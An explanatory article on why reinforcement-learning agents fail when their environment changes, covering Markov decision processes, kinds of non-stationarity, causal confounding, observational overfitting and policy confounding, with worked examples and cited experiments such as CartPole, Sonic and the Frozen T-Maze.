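# Why reinforcement-learning agents fail when their environment changes, and how they come to rely on spurious correlations

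## How reinforcement learning works and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, but over many repetitions it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, lists applications including inventory control, recommender systems, road traffic, cloud computing and robotics, in all of which conditions can change while the agent is operating.

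Classical reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the environment does not change. An agent trained in a fixed environment learns whatever rule earns reward there, and that rule may depend on a coincidence, such as a landmark that was always beside the goal. While the environment stays the same, the agent cannot distinguish such a rule from a sound one by reward alone. When the environment changes, the landmark may no longer be beside the goal, and an agent that relied on it fails, sometimes on a task that is no harder than before.

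### The decision problem

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The probabilities p are called the dynamics. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For an agent that drives a taxi, the state might be the car's position and whether it carries a passenger, the actions might be to wait or to drive to another district, and the reward might be the fare.

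A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define as the discounted sum of the rewards to come:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts in full if it arrives on the next step, as 9 if it arrives one step later, and as about 1.2 if it arrives twenty steps later. The value of a state, v_π(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows π. The action-value q_π(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. An agent that had the action-values of the best policy could act optimally just by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

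### Learning values from samples

The agent usually has neither the dynamics nor the reward function, only its own experience of them. Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action, and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

α is the learning rate, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the taxi's estimate for waiting at the station is 5. It waits, earns 2, and ends up in a state where the best estimate is 6. With γ = 0.9, the value of waiting based on this experience is 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4, which is 2.4 above the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 7.4, to 5.24.

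Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that these estimates converge to the optimal action-values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores each value separately, as in a table. Large problems have too many states for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead, which the proof does not cover.

PPO, DQN and SAC are three deep algorithms that researchers commonly test. When the environment changes, the main difference between them is the data they learn from. Singh and colleagues distinguish on-policy algorithms, which update their values only from the experience of the policy they are executing, from off-policy ones, which may also use actions the agent did not take. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the highest-valued next action, even if the agent does not go on to take it. PPO (proximal policy optimization)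 is on-policy. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes several updates from it, and discards it. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer, a large store of past transitions. It samples from the buffer at random, so an update may use transitions collected by a much earlier policy. SAC (soft actor-critic) also learns from a replay buffer, but it trains a separate network for the policy, rewards that policy for keeping some randomness, and suits continuous actions such as steering angles. Soon after the environment changes, PPO is learning only from new data, while a large replay buffer still holds mostly old transitions.

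### Where the assumption of a fixed environment enters

Convergence also requires that the transition probabilities and the rewards not vary over time, as Padakandla explains. This is the stationarity assumption. Every update relies on it, because a value estimate is an average of past outcomes that the agent uses to predict future ones.

If α shrinks as 1/k at the k-th visit, the estimate is exactly the mean of the k samples so far. The computer scientist Humphrys observes that a single new sample then makes little difference in a state the agent has visited many times. This is useful when all samples come from the same distribution, because the noise averages out. But it slows learning when rewards change. For example, an agent might choose between two actions that have no later consequences, where action A has given a reward of 10 on each of 100 trials and action B always gives 6. If A's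 reward then drops to 0, its average falls below 6 only after 67 bad trials. After 1,000 good trials, it would take 667. With a constant α of 0.1, the estimate falls below 6 after five bad trials, however long the history, but it never settles when rewards are noisy.

The update also relies on this assumption in the term max Q(s′,a′), which is estimated from old data. In the taxi example, suppose the next state has lost all its value, so the 6 should be 0. The correct target for waiting is now 2, but the update still raises the estimate from 5 towards 7.4. In this way, outdated values spread to states where nothing has changed.

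Stationarity also affects which policies an agent needs to consider. In a fixed MDP, it only needs to consider policies that choose an action based on the current state. Padakandla points out that if the MDP can change, such a policy may not be optimal, so the agent would also have to consider policies that depend on time and the whole history, and there are too many of those to search. Researchers often measure performance in a changing MDP by dynamic regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with one that always uses the best policy for the moment.

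### Kinds of change

An environment is stationary if its rules stay fixed, even if things in it move. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of obstacles that always move one cell per step. What the agent sees keeps changing, but the environment is stationary because the rule does not change. If the obstacles start to move two cells per step, or at random, the dynamics have changed and the environment is non-stationary. By the same reasoning, the data an agent collects will change as the agent improves, even if the environment stays the same.

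Run and Ding (2026) survey agents that adapt from their recent history without retraining. Their paper, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, classifies genuine changes by what changes, how the change unfolds and how visible it is. These properties vary independently. For example, both rewards and dynamics can change suddenly or gradually.

A structural break is an abrupt, lasting change in the environment, such as a bridge closing overnight and staying closed. Padakandla calls the moment of such a change a changepoint and describes the environment as a sequence of MDPs, one for each regime, or stretch between changepoints.

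Drift is gradual change in the environment. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* gives the example of grocery prices, which fluctuate in the short term and rise slowly in the long term, so last week's price predicts today's better than last year's does. In one common formal definition, given by Khetarpal and colleagues, the difference between the environment at two moments is at most a constant times the time between them. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models drift with a hidden parameter that follows, for instance, a noisy sine wave, so the dynamics change gradually and can return to what they were before.

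Regimes can recur. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a taxi agent that meets the morning rush, the lunch hour and the evening rush every day. If it tunes its policy only to the current period, it loses what it learned about the others, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Discarding old data makes sense after a permanent break, such as the loss of a bridge, but if the bridge closes only in winter, the old data will be useful again when it reopens.

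Rewards can change while the dynamics stay the same. For example, the taxi company might stop paying by distance and start paying by completed trip. The streets and passengers are the same, so everything the agent has learned about where its actions lead still holds, but its ranking of those actions may not. Run and Ding note that behaviour that was optimal before such a switch can become a misleading example afterwards.

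Finally, the observations can change while the world does not. If a mechanic switches a car's speedometer from miles to kilometres per hour, a reading of 60 means a lower speed than before. Such changes can be hard to notice. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case with two positions, left and right. At first the agent starts on the left in 70% of episodes, and its camera is accurate. Later it starts there in only 30% of episodes, but the camera now swaps the two sides, so the agent still sees "left" at the start 70% of the time. The change shows only when the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way. None of the studies in their selection tested a change in the observation mechanism, so that literature's claims of general robustness are untested for this kind of change.

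Changes in dynamics can be just as hard to detect. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) deals with changes that do not affect what the agent experiences under its current policy. Someone who always leaves by the front door will not find out that the back door is now locked. The agent has to deliberately depart from its usual behavior to detect such a change.

When reading experiments, it also matters when the environment changes and whether the agent influences the change. The change may happen between training and deployment, or while the agent is still acting and perhaps learning. Khetarpal and colleagues call a change passive if the agent's behaviour has no influence on it and active if it does, and they find that the clear majority of experiments in their field use passive changes.

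### A changing environment as a fixed one with a hidden variable

A changing environment can also be described as a fixed one whose state the agent only partly observes. If the dynamics p(s′|s,a,t) depend on the time t, we can include t in the state, so that the full state is the pair (s,t). The probabilities of moving from one full state to the next are then fixed, but the agent observes only s. Khetarpal and colleagues state this equivalence as a formal proposition that an MDP with changing dynamics or rewards is a stationary, partially observable MDP.

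The hidden part can also be a mode rather than the clock. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes hidden-mode MDPs, in which the environment has a small number of modes, each a stationary MDP, and exactly one is active at any time. Suppose the taxi waiting at the station gets a passenger within ten minutes with probability 0.8 in rush mode and 0.2 in quiet mode. If both modes are equally common, an agent that ignores modes will learn a probability of 0.5, which is wrong in both. An agent that tracks the mode starts with a probability of 0.5 for rush mode. This falls to 0.2 after ten minutes without a passenger, and to about 0.06 after ten more, if the mode has not switched in between. The agent keeps its rush-hour policy throughout and can return to it as soon as passengers appear.

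This makes the hidden-variable view attractive, but the problem is still hard. According to *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020), every hidden-mode MDP has an equivalent partially observable MDP, and solving one is PSPACE-complete, so in practice only small cases can be solved exactly. If the hidden variable is time itself, each value occurs once and the agent never gets a second sample. Khetarpal and colleagues write that an environment that changes arbitrarily gives no consistent signal, which makes learning in it impossible. Every method for changing environments therefore has to assume some structure, such as few modes, slow drift or rare breaks.

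### Correlation, causation and do(x)

Besides shifting the dynamics, a hidden variable can make two things correlate even though neither affects the other. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023), whose formal model adds such a variable to the MDP, gives the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness does not cause the traffic, but the two correlate because people's daily routines put more cars on the road during the day. A variable that influences two others, as the time of day does here, is a confounder, and the correlation it produces between them is spurious.

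Causal inference uses different notation for observing a variable and for setting it. P(Y|X=x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y|do(X=x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x from outside. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that this intervention replaces whatever normally determines X and leaves every other mechanism in place.

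Suppose a road is bright for twelve hours a day and dark for twelve, with heavy traffic in 80% of the bright hours and 20% of the dark ones. Then P(heavy|bright) = 0.8. If floodlights keep the road bright around the clock, an intervention written do(bright), and people keep their routines, traffic is still heavy in 80% of the daytime hours and 20% of the night hours, so P(heavy|do(bright)) = 0.5. Keeping the road dark around the clock would also give 0.5 under the same assumption, so brightness has no effect on traffic here, even though it predicts traffic well.

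A forecaster who only wants to predict traffic can rely on the correlation as long as the routine lasts, but it fails when the confounder changes. In Ding and colleagues' example, a special event fills the road at night, and a policy that has learned to expect empty roads in the dark has no sound response.

A reinforcement-learning agent can pick up spurious correlations even though it constantly intervenes in its environment, because it intervenes only on its own actions. When the car brakes, its policy determined the braking, so what follows is evidence about the effect of braking. The car only observes the brightness and the traffic, with whatever correlations the training environment contains, and its policy takes them as inputs. Deng and colleagues consider the risk of spurious correlations greatest when the agent learns from recorded data, and so cannot try actions for itself, or when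 it sees only part of the state.

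## How reward training selects correlations that happen to hold

An agent can come to rely on a spurious correlation even when nothing goes wrong in training. Sometimes relying on it earns the most reward, so a perfect learning algorithm would learn to do the same.

### When the shortcut is the best policy

Suppose a machine contains a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. Before answering, the agent sees a sensor reading that is correct 80% of the time. It also sees a cue, a lamp that matches the bit 95% of the time because the person who set up the training environment happened to wire it that way. The lamp's mismatches are independent of the sensor's errors.

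The lamp and the sensor are both right in 76% of rounds (0.95 × 0.80) and both wrong in 1%. They disagree in the other 23%, with the lamp right in 19% of all rounds (0.95 × 0.20) and the sensor right in 4% (0.05 × 0.80). Since the choice between them matters only when they disagree, the best policy follows the lamp in every round and ignores the sensor. It earns 0.95 on average, and no way of combining the two signals earns more. Following the sensor earns 0.80.

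If the environment changes so that the lamp lights up at random, the trained policy earns 0.50. If someone reverses the wiring, so that the lamp is wrong 95% of the time, the policy earns 0.05. A policy that followed the sensor would still earn 0.80 in both cases, because the sensor works as well as before.

The training data do not reveal this. Neither signal affects the bit. Setting the lamp to 1, written do(lamp = 1), leaves the bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so does forcing the sensor's display to show 1. The sensor is the safer guide because the bit physically produces its reading, and that mechanism will probably stay in place. The lamp agreed with the bit only because of how someone arranged the training environment. But the agent sees only the recorded values, not how they were produced, and in those values the lamp matches the bit more often than the sensor does.

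Longer training, a larger network or a better optimizer would therefore not help, since each would bring the agent closer to the policy that ignores the sensor. That policy is sometimes the better choice. If the lamp will turn to noise with probability p, following it earns 0.95 − 0.45p on average, which beats the sensor's 0.80 as long as p is below one third. If the lamp's signal might reverse instead, the threshold is one sixth. Someone who knew p could use these thresholds to choose a policy, but ordinary reward training in a fixed environment is equivalent to setting p to zero.

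### Whether an acting agent already learns causes

A serious objection to this worry is that confounding misleads people who only observe, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent acts. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that when an agent learns by direct interaction, the conditional probabilities it estimates from its own experience are also the probabilities that would follow from an intervention, because nothing unobserved influences its choice of action. A hidden variable therefore cannot affect both the action and the reward, as a confounder would.

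*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes doctors who choose aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill, although their records don't include severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patients are severe cases. Treatment raises survival from 30% to 50% among severe cases and from 80% to 90% among mild ones. The doctors treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. In their records, 54% of treated patients survive and 75% of untreated ones do, so a treatment that helps both groups looks harmful. An agent that picks treatments itself, with no information about severity, will treat severe and mild cases equally often. It will observe 70% survival with treatment and 55% without, which is the true average effect.

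The survey's formulas show what has changed. With u for the hidden variable, s for what the agent sees and R for the reward:

E[R | s, a] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

The two formulas differ only in the weight they give each value of u. In the doctors' records, the choice of treatment carries some information about severity, so P(u | s, a) differs from P(u | s). If the agent chooses its action from s alone, the action adds no information about u, and the two formulas give the same answer.

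*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) reaches the same result, provided that the policy has some chance of trying every action in every situation. The argument also applies to recorded data if whoever collected the data used no information that the learner lacks. Recordings of people playing Atari games should qualify, because the players have only the picture and the sound, but the doctors' records do not. A replay buffer also qualifies if the agent's own earlier policies filled it. Confounding of the action is mainly a danger when someone with other information chose the actions, although Deng and colleagues describe both off-policy and offline learning as exposed to spurious correlations.

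So the objection holds for the agent's actions but not for the features it uses to choose them. In the lamp example, s is the lamp and the sensor reading, u is the bit, and the agent correctly learns that answering 1 when the lamp shows 1 gives an expected reward of 0.95. This is a real effect of answering 1, but it depends on P(u | s), the probability of the bit given what the agent sees. That probability reflects an ordinary correlation, which holds only while the wiring stays the same. To discover that the lamp does not affect the bit, the agent would have to set the lamp itself and find that E[R | do(lamp = 1), do(answer = 1)] is 0.5, but none of its actions change the lamp.

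Deng and colleagues call a policy a soft intervention because it changes how the action is chosen but keeps the action dependent on the state. Spurious correlations enter through that dependence. Ding and colleagues similarly note that the ability to intervene does not fully remove confounding between parts of the state.

How far the objection applies therefore depends on what the agent can do. If one of its actions switched the lamp on and off, enough exploration would show that the lamp is useless. A self-driving car cannot run the same test on the sun, because it cannot switch the sun off. An agent that has stopped exploring may also fail to run tests it could run, and its own habits can even create new correlations.

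### A confounder inside the state

Ding and colleagues turned this remaining problem into a formal model, the state-confounded MDP. To the ordinary rule s_{t+1} ~ P(· | s_t, a_t) it adds a variable c_t that the agent does not observe. The environment draws c_t from a distribution P^c, and each component i of the next state then depends on it:

c_t ~ P^c, and s^i_{t+1} ~ P^i(· | s_t, a_t, c_t) for every i

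The reward still depends only on the state and the action, and the policy does not use c_t to choose the action. The model is thus designed to exclude the doctors' problem. Its confounder links one component of the state to another.

The driving example from the previous section fits this pattern if c is day or night, with heavy traffic 80% of the time by day and 20% by night. Averaging over c gives four probabilities for the car's next conditions: 0.4 for bright and heavy, 0.1 for bright and light, 0.1 for dark and heavy, and 0.4 for dark and light. An ordinary MDP would store only these four probabilities. Ding and colleagues point out that any ordinary MDP is equivalent to at least one state-confounded MDP, because averaging over the confounder recovers the ordinary transition probabilities. As long as P^c stays fixed, the two models therefore predict the same data, and no amount of training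 experience can distinguish them.

They differ in which changes they treat as likely. In the state-confounded model, the mechanisms P^i stay the same while the confounder's distribution changes. Suppose c has a third value, a festival night, when the road is always dark and traffic is heavy 90% of the time. Training included no festival nights, but now every night is one. The probability of dark and heavy rises from 0.1 to 0.45, dark and light falls from 0.4 to 0.05, and the daytime probabilities stay the same. These shifts all follow from the change in one hidden cause.

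Robust reinforcement learning, the older approach to uncertain dynamics, usually prepares a policy for every set of transition probabilities within some distance of the training ones. The festival is far away by that measure, because it moves 0.35 of the total probability from one outcome to another. Preparing for all shifts of that size makes the policy overcautious, since many of them have no plausible cause, but preparing only for smaller shifts leaves out the festival.

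Ding and colleagues prove that the difference can be large. They construct problems with a two-valued confounder whose distribution may shift. When the allowed shift exceeds one half, every policy that is optimal under the older approach loses at least T/8 in the worst case compared with the best policy for the confounded problem. T is the number of steps and the reward per step is at most 1, so the loss is at least an eighth of the highest conceivable return. This holds for any choice of distance in the older approach. Because they built these problems for the proof, the theorem shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

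Their experiments give some idea of how large the damage is in less artificial settings. They planted spurious correlations in eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, trained several agents, and then broke the correlations. Results are scaled so that SAC, the standard algorithm among them, scores 1.00 on every task in training conditions. In four tasks, the correlation linked something the agent needed with something it didn't, such as traffic with brightness, and breaking it lowered SAC's scores to 0.63, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.16. In the other four, it linked two things the agent needed, such as the positions of a door and its handle, and SAC's scores fell to 0.81, 0.26, 0.13 and, on the door task, 0.08.

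A robot that opens doors needs to know where both the door and the handle are, so neither feature should be removed as a useless shortcut. But the robot must not use one position as a substitute for the other. When a correlation broke, SAC lost a fifth of its reward on one task and nearly all of it on another, so the presence of a spurious correlation in training is not enough to predict how badly an agent will fail.

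### An agent that did not need the shortcut

In the lamp example, the agent earned more by using the cue than it could have with the sensor alone. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested a case where the agent didn't need an extra cue. CartPole is a standard control task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole from falling, and earns one point per step for up to 500 steps. Four measurements describe the situation completely: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An agent can reach the full 500 points using only these four numbers.

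Da Costa Cunha and colleagues added eight spurious features to these four core ones. During training, the spurious features carried a signal about the best action, in a different form in each of four training domains. At test time, they replaced the signal with pure noise and left the core features unchanged. They ran this with the usual pole, a pole twice as long, and a pole three times as heavy. They compared standard PPO, which received all twelve features, with what they call CausalPPO, which was PPO with only the four core features. The returns were as follows.

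| Pole | All twelve features, training | All twelve features, shortcut replaced by noise | Core features only, training | Core features only, shortcut replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Long | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

Standard PPO lost between 95% and 97% of its return, although its input still contained all the correct information it needed to balance the pole. An analysis of feature importance showed that it used both core and spurious features. An agent that uses the core features can still collapse if it also depends on a signal that turns into noise, because the noise then affects how it moves the cart at every step.

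In training, the agent without the shortcut scored higher with the usual pole (500 against 416) and the long pole (487 against 460). Standard PPO could therefore have scored higher in these cases by ignoring the eight extra features. Maximizing reward cannot explain why it relied on them, so the explanation must lie in how it learned. The shortcut agent scored higher in training only with the heavy pole (490 against 346), plausibly because that pole is slow to master from the core features and the shortcut offered quicker progress.

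The survey reports that CausalPPO closes 99.8% to 100% of the gap between training and test performance. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers specified which features the algorithm should ignore, and its remaining inputs did not change between training and test. The result confirms that a policy is unaffected by signals it doesn't receive, but it doesn't show how to identify the signals to exclude, which is the hard part of any real problem.

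The shortcut was also deliberately strong. It directly indicated the best action and occupied eight of the twelve inputs. The experiment shows what PPO can do when such a signal is available, but not how often training environments contain one. It also doesn't establish why performance collapsed. The policy may have depended on the shortcut to make good decisions, or large random inputs may have disrupted decisions that were otherwise sound. A run with the eight features held constant would help distinguish between these causes.

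### Observational overfitting

Agents can also learn shortcuts that nobody deliberately put in their environment. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving the character to the right, until the agents reached a score of 5,000. They then made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence the agent's choice. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, as well as background objects such as clouds.

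Both make sense as shortcuts. The game is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same situation at the same time, and the agent can judge when to jump about as well from the timer as from the sight of an obstacle. The clouds move backwards as the character moves forwards, so they also correlate with progress. Song and colleagues trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached a score of 5,000. Because it could not see obstacles, enemies or the ground, it had learned something close to a fixed schedule of actions.

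Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the score on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are modest but probably real. Both scores were still far below 5,000. The test levels differ from the training levels in much more than the timer, and the rectangle leaves other features, such as the clouds, visible.

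Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. The agent overfits to properties of the observation that are irrelevant to the dynamics. To isolate it from other causes of poor generalization, they keep a single underlying MDP and change only how its state appears to the agent:

observation = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

Here s is the true state, f(s) is the part of the picture that stays the same across levels, such as the character and the enemies, and g_θ(s) is the part that varies, such as the background. The number θ identifies the level, and h combines the two parts into one observation. The gap that measures overfitting is the agent's average reward on its training levels minus its average reward over all levels the generator can produce. A policy that ignores g_θ has a gap of zero because all levels are the same to it.

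This differs from the state-confounded MDP in where the change takes place. In that setting, a festival puts real cars on a dark road, and the self-driving car needs to respond to them. A new background in the game doesn't change the task, so a sound policy should behave as before.

In both models, more than one policy fits the training data. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many policies can fit what the agent has observed, but few capture the underlying mechanism. For example, suppose the state is a single number x and the correct action is 2x. The observation contains x twice, once from f and once from g. A linear policy multiplies the first copy by w₁ and the second by w₂, and acts on the sum. On the training level, every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 is perfect. On a new level where g shows −x instead of x, the weights (2, 0)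 still give 2x, but (1, 1) gives 0 and (0, 2) gives −2x, the opposite of the correct action.

Adding a second training level on which g shows −x would leave w₂ = 0 as the only solution, since both w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ − w₂ = 2 would have to hold. Varied training levels therefore help when they break the correlation. In the CartPole study, the signal also varied between training domains, but each domain still had a signal, and standard PPO learned to use it.

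### Why gradient training favours features that are easy to learn

When many policies perform equally well in training, the learning procedure determines which one the agent ends up with. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

In the example above, the two inputs are identical on the training level, so each step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount and never shifts weight from the background to the input that stays reliable when the environment changes. Learning stops when the weights sum to 2, because the error is then zero. Training that starts from (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 1), with half of the policy depending on the background, and training that starts from (0.3, 0.5) ends at (0.9, 1.1).

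Song and colleagues prove a general version of this for a one-step linear control problem, where gradient descent cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on g_θ. In their experiments on the full linear quadratic regulator, a textbook problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions, so a more detailed background gives the agent more to overfit to.

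These results explain why a useless feature gets a share of the policy, but not why it might get more than its share. That depends on the size of the signals. Suppose the machine with the hidden bit has a lamp coded as +1 or −1 and a perfect sensor coded as +0.1 or −0.1. The agent multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results into a score z, and answers 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both weights start at zero, so this probability is initially 0.5. The agent then learns by gradient ascent on its expected reward.

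At the start, the gradient for each weight is a quarter of the average product of the input and the right answer, with the answer also coded as +1 or −1. For the lamp this is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, because the lamp is right 95% of the time and wrong 5%. For the sensor it is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Computing the score multiplies the sensor's weight by 0.1 again, so the sensor's contribution grows at a rate of 0.0025, compared with 0.225 for the lamp. The sensor is always right, but its contribution grows 90 times more slowly because its signal is fainter.

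Once the agent follows the lamp with 99% probability, the sensor barely affects its choices. The agent earns about 0.94, although a policy that followed the sensor would earn 1.00. It can still recover, but slowly, because it finds out that the other answer was better only by trying it, which it now does in 1% of rounds. In supervised learning, the lamp's occasional mistakes would often correct the problem quickly, because the right answers are supplied and, under the usual loss function, a confident mistake produces a strong correction. In this model, a round contributes to the gradient in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the agent's preferred answer. That factor is 0.25 at the start and 0.0099 at 99%, about 25 times smaller, and it is equally small whether the lamp is right or wrong. Algorithms that reward randomness in the policy, such as SAC, weaken this effect by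 keeping p further from 1.

Making an input a tenth as large is a simple stand-in for making it hard to learn. In a video game, a network may be able to compute an enemy's position only after several layers have learned to recognize shapes, while a timer is a bright patch in a fixed place. The calculation suggests that the network will learn to use the timer first, and that further training will do little to change this. But the calculation uses a model with only two weights, and deep networks behave less predictably. The heavy-pole result in the CartPole study is consistent with this account, but it is a single comparison and could have other explanations.

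Song and colleagues found better evidence that the learning procedure determines which correlations an agent relies on by changing the network while keeping the task the same. In the linear control problem, they replaced the single layer of weights with several stacked linear layers. The set of possible policies stayed the same, because stacked linear layers can represent only what a single layer can, but the gap between training and test performance shrank. Wider layers had the same effect. Results were less consistent with nonlinear networks and PPO, where improvements depended on the task and on details such as the activation function.

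In another test, Song and colleagues showed the agents only the irrelevant part of the observation, g_θ(s), so the agents could succeed only by memorizing each training level. When the underlying task was linear control, the smallest of three image-processing networks, with about 600,000 parameters, could memorize 30 levels but not 50. A network with 622,000 parameters could memorize 2 levels but not 5, and the largest, with 823,000, could not memorize even 2. The networks differ in design as well as size, and Song and colleagues attribute the result to the larger networks' extra residual blocks (layers with a connection that bypasses them). Because the largest network was the worst at memorizing levels, capacity alone is a poor guide to which correlations an agent will pick up.

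## How an agent's own behaviour creates false correlations

The links between the lamp and the hidden bit, and between daylight and heavy traffic, existed before any agent arrived. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes correlations that exist only because the agent behaves in a regular way, which it calls policy confounding. In one example, an office robot fetches coffee by way of a corridor and makes copies in the printer room. During training it enters the printer room only when someone wants copies, so it learns to make copies whenever it is there. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee by the longer route through the printer room and returns with a copy of a paper.

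### The Frozen T-Maze

Their main example is a small grid maze with two goals at the far end. In the starting cell, the agent sees a green or purple signal that shows which goal is correct. Reaching the correct goal gives a reward of +1, reaching the other gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start. Its input includes a stack of past observations, which gives it a memory.

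Once the agent has found the shortest route to each goal, it always moves up after a green signal and down after a purple one. The two routes don't overlap, so its location then shows which signal it saw. The agent can continue to the end of its route without remembering the signal.

How well location predicts the signal depends on the policy. Suppose the two signals are equally common and the agent takes the matching route with probability q. Then the signal was green in a fraction q of the episodes in which the agent takes the upper route. If the agent forgets the signal and continues to the nearest goal, it earns 2q − 1 on average at the goal. If it remembers the signal and crosses over when it has to, it earns 1, minus a small penalty for the extra steps. Ignoring that penalty, the incentive to remember the signal shrinks as the agent gets better at choosing the matching route, from 1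 per episode when q is 0.5 to 0.2 when q is 0.9 and zero when q is 1.

Suau and colleagues tested whether agents had stopped using the signal by putting them in a second version of the maze. Halfway along, a patch of ice slides the agent from the upper route to the lower one, or from the lower to the upper. An agent that saw green is now on the lower route, and if it chooses a goal by its location, it walks to the purple goal and receives a reward of −1.

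The signal, goals and rewards are unchanged, and the agent could have crossed between the routes in the original maze too. Suau and colleagues therefore call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalization, meaning the agent cannot cope with paths it doesn't usually take through a familiar environment. Similarly, the printer room is already part of the coffee robot's environment, whereas a wet office floor would be a new condition.

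### Representations that work under only one policy

The formal account treats a state s as a list of observed variables, including past ones if the agent needs memory. A state representation Φ(s) keeps some of these variables and drops the others, so it groups together all states that agree on the variables it keeps. It is a Markov state representation if dropping the rest loses nothing that matters for rewards or for what happens next. For all states s and s′ and all actions a:

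R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)

P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

In the T-Maze, the initial signal and the current location together satisfy both equations. This representation is also minimal, because removing either variable makes it non-Markov.

A policy-Markov, or π-Markov, representation has to satisfy the same equations only for the states that the policy π visits and the actions that π takes there:

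R(s, a) = R^π(Φ(s), a)

P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

The superscript π means the right-hand sides count only states that π visits. Under the best policy for the T-Maze, location alone is π-Markov from the second step on. A policy that never moves needs no variables, since every step is the same.

Policy confounding is the difference between observing a representation and setting it. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some states and some action, at least one of these holds:

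R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

P^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ P^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

Here do(Φ(s)) covers every state that shares the kept values, including states that π never visits. When the trained agent is at the green goal, the reward is always +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. But if someone places an agent there, the reward may be +1 or −1, because the signal may have been either colour.

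Theorem 1 of *Bad Habits* states that if a π-Markov representation uses only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation, then π confounds it. Without confounding, setting the kept variables would give the same rewards and transitions as observing them, so the smaller representation would be Markov for all states, contradicting the minimality of the larger one. Any such reduction in variables therefore depends on the policy. The theorem doesn't show that a learning agent will drop the variables, which has to be tested by experiment.

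The agent has still learned a real effect of its actions, because continuing along the upper route does lead to +1 in the states it visits. As in the lamp example, that effect depends on P(u|s), but here u is the forgotten signal, and the agent's own policy determines P(u|s). The agent could test the correlation by crossing to the other route, but a well-trained agent has no reason to.

### When agents form the habit

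Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in three grid worlds, including the T-Maze, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. In Key2Door, another of the three, the agent has to pick up a key near one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It sees its location but not whether it has the key. During training it starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test it starts next to the last cell, without the key.

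Diversion shows that the problem does not depend on memory. The agent sees everything it needs. Seven bits give its column, and an eighth gives its row. Its best path stays in the top row, so it can ignore the eighth bit. In the test, a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row.

PPO showed the same pattern in all three. Its return in the altered environment first rose along with its training return, then fell as the agent settled on one path, even though it was still doing well in training. DQN kept performing optimally in both the training and altered environments long after it had found the best policy.

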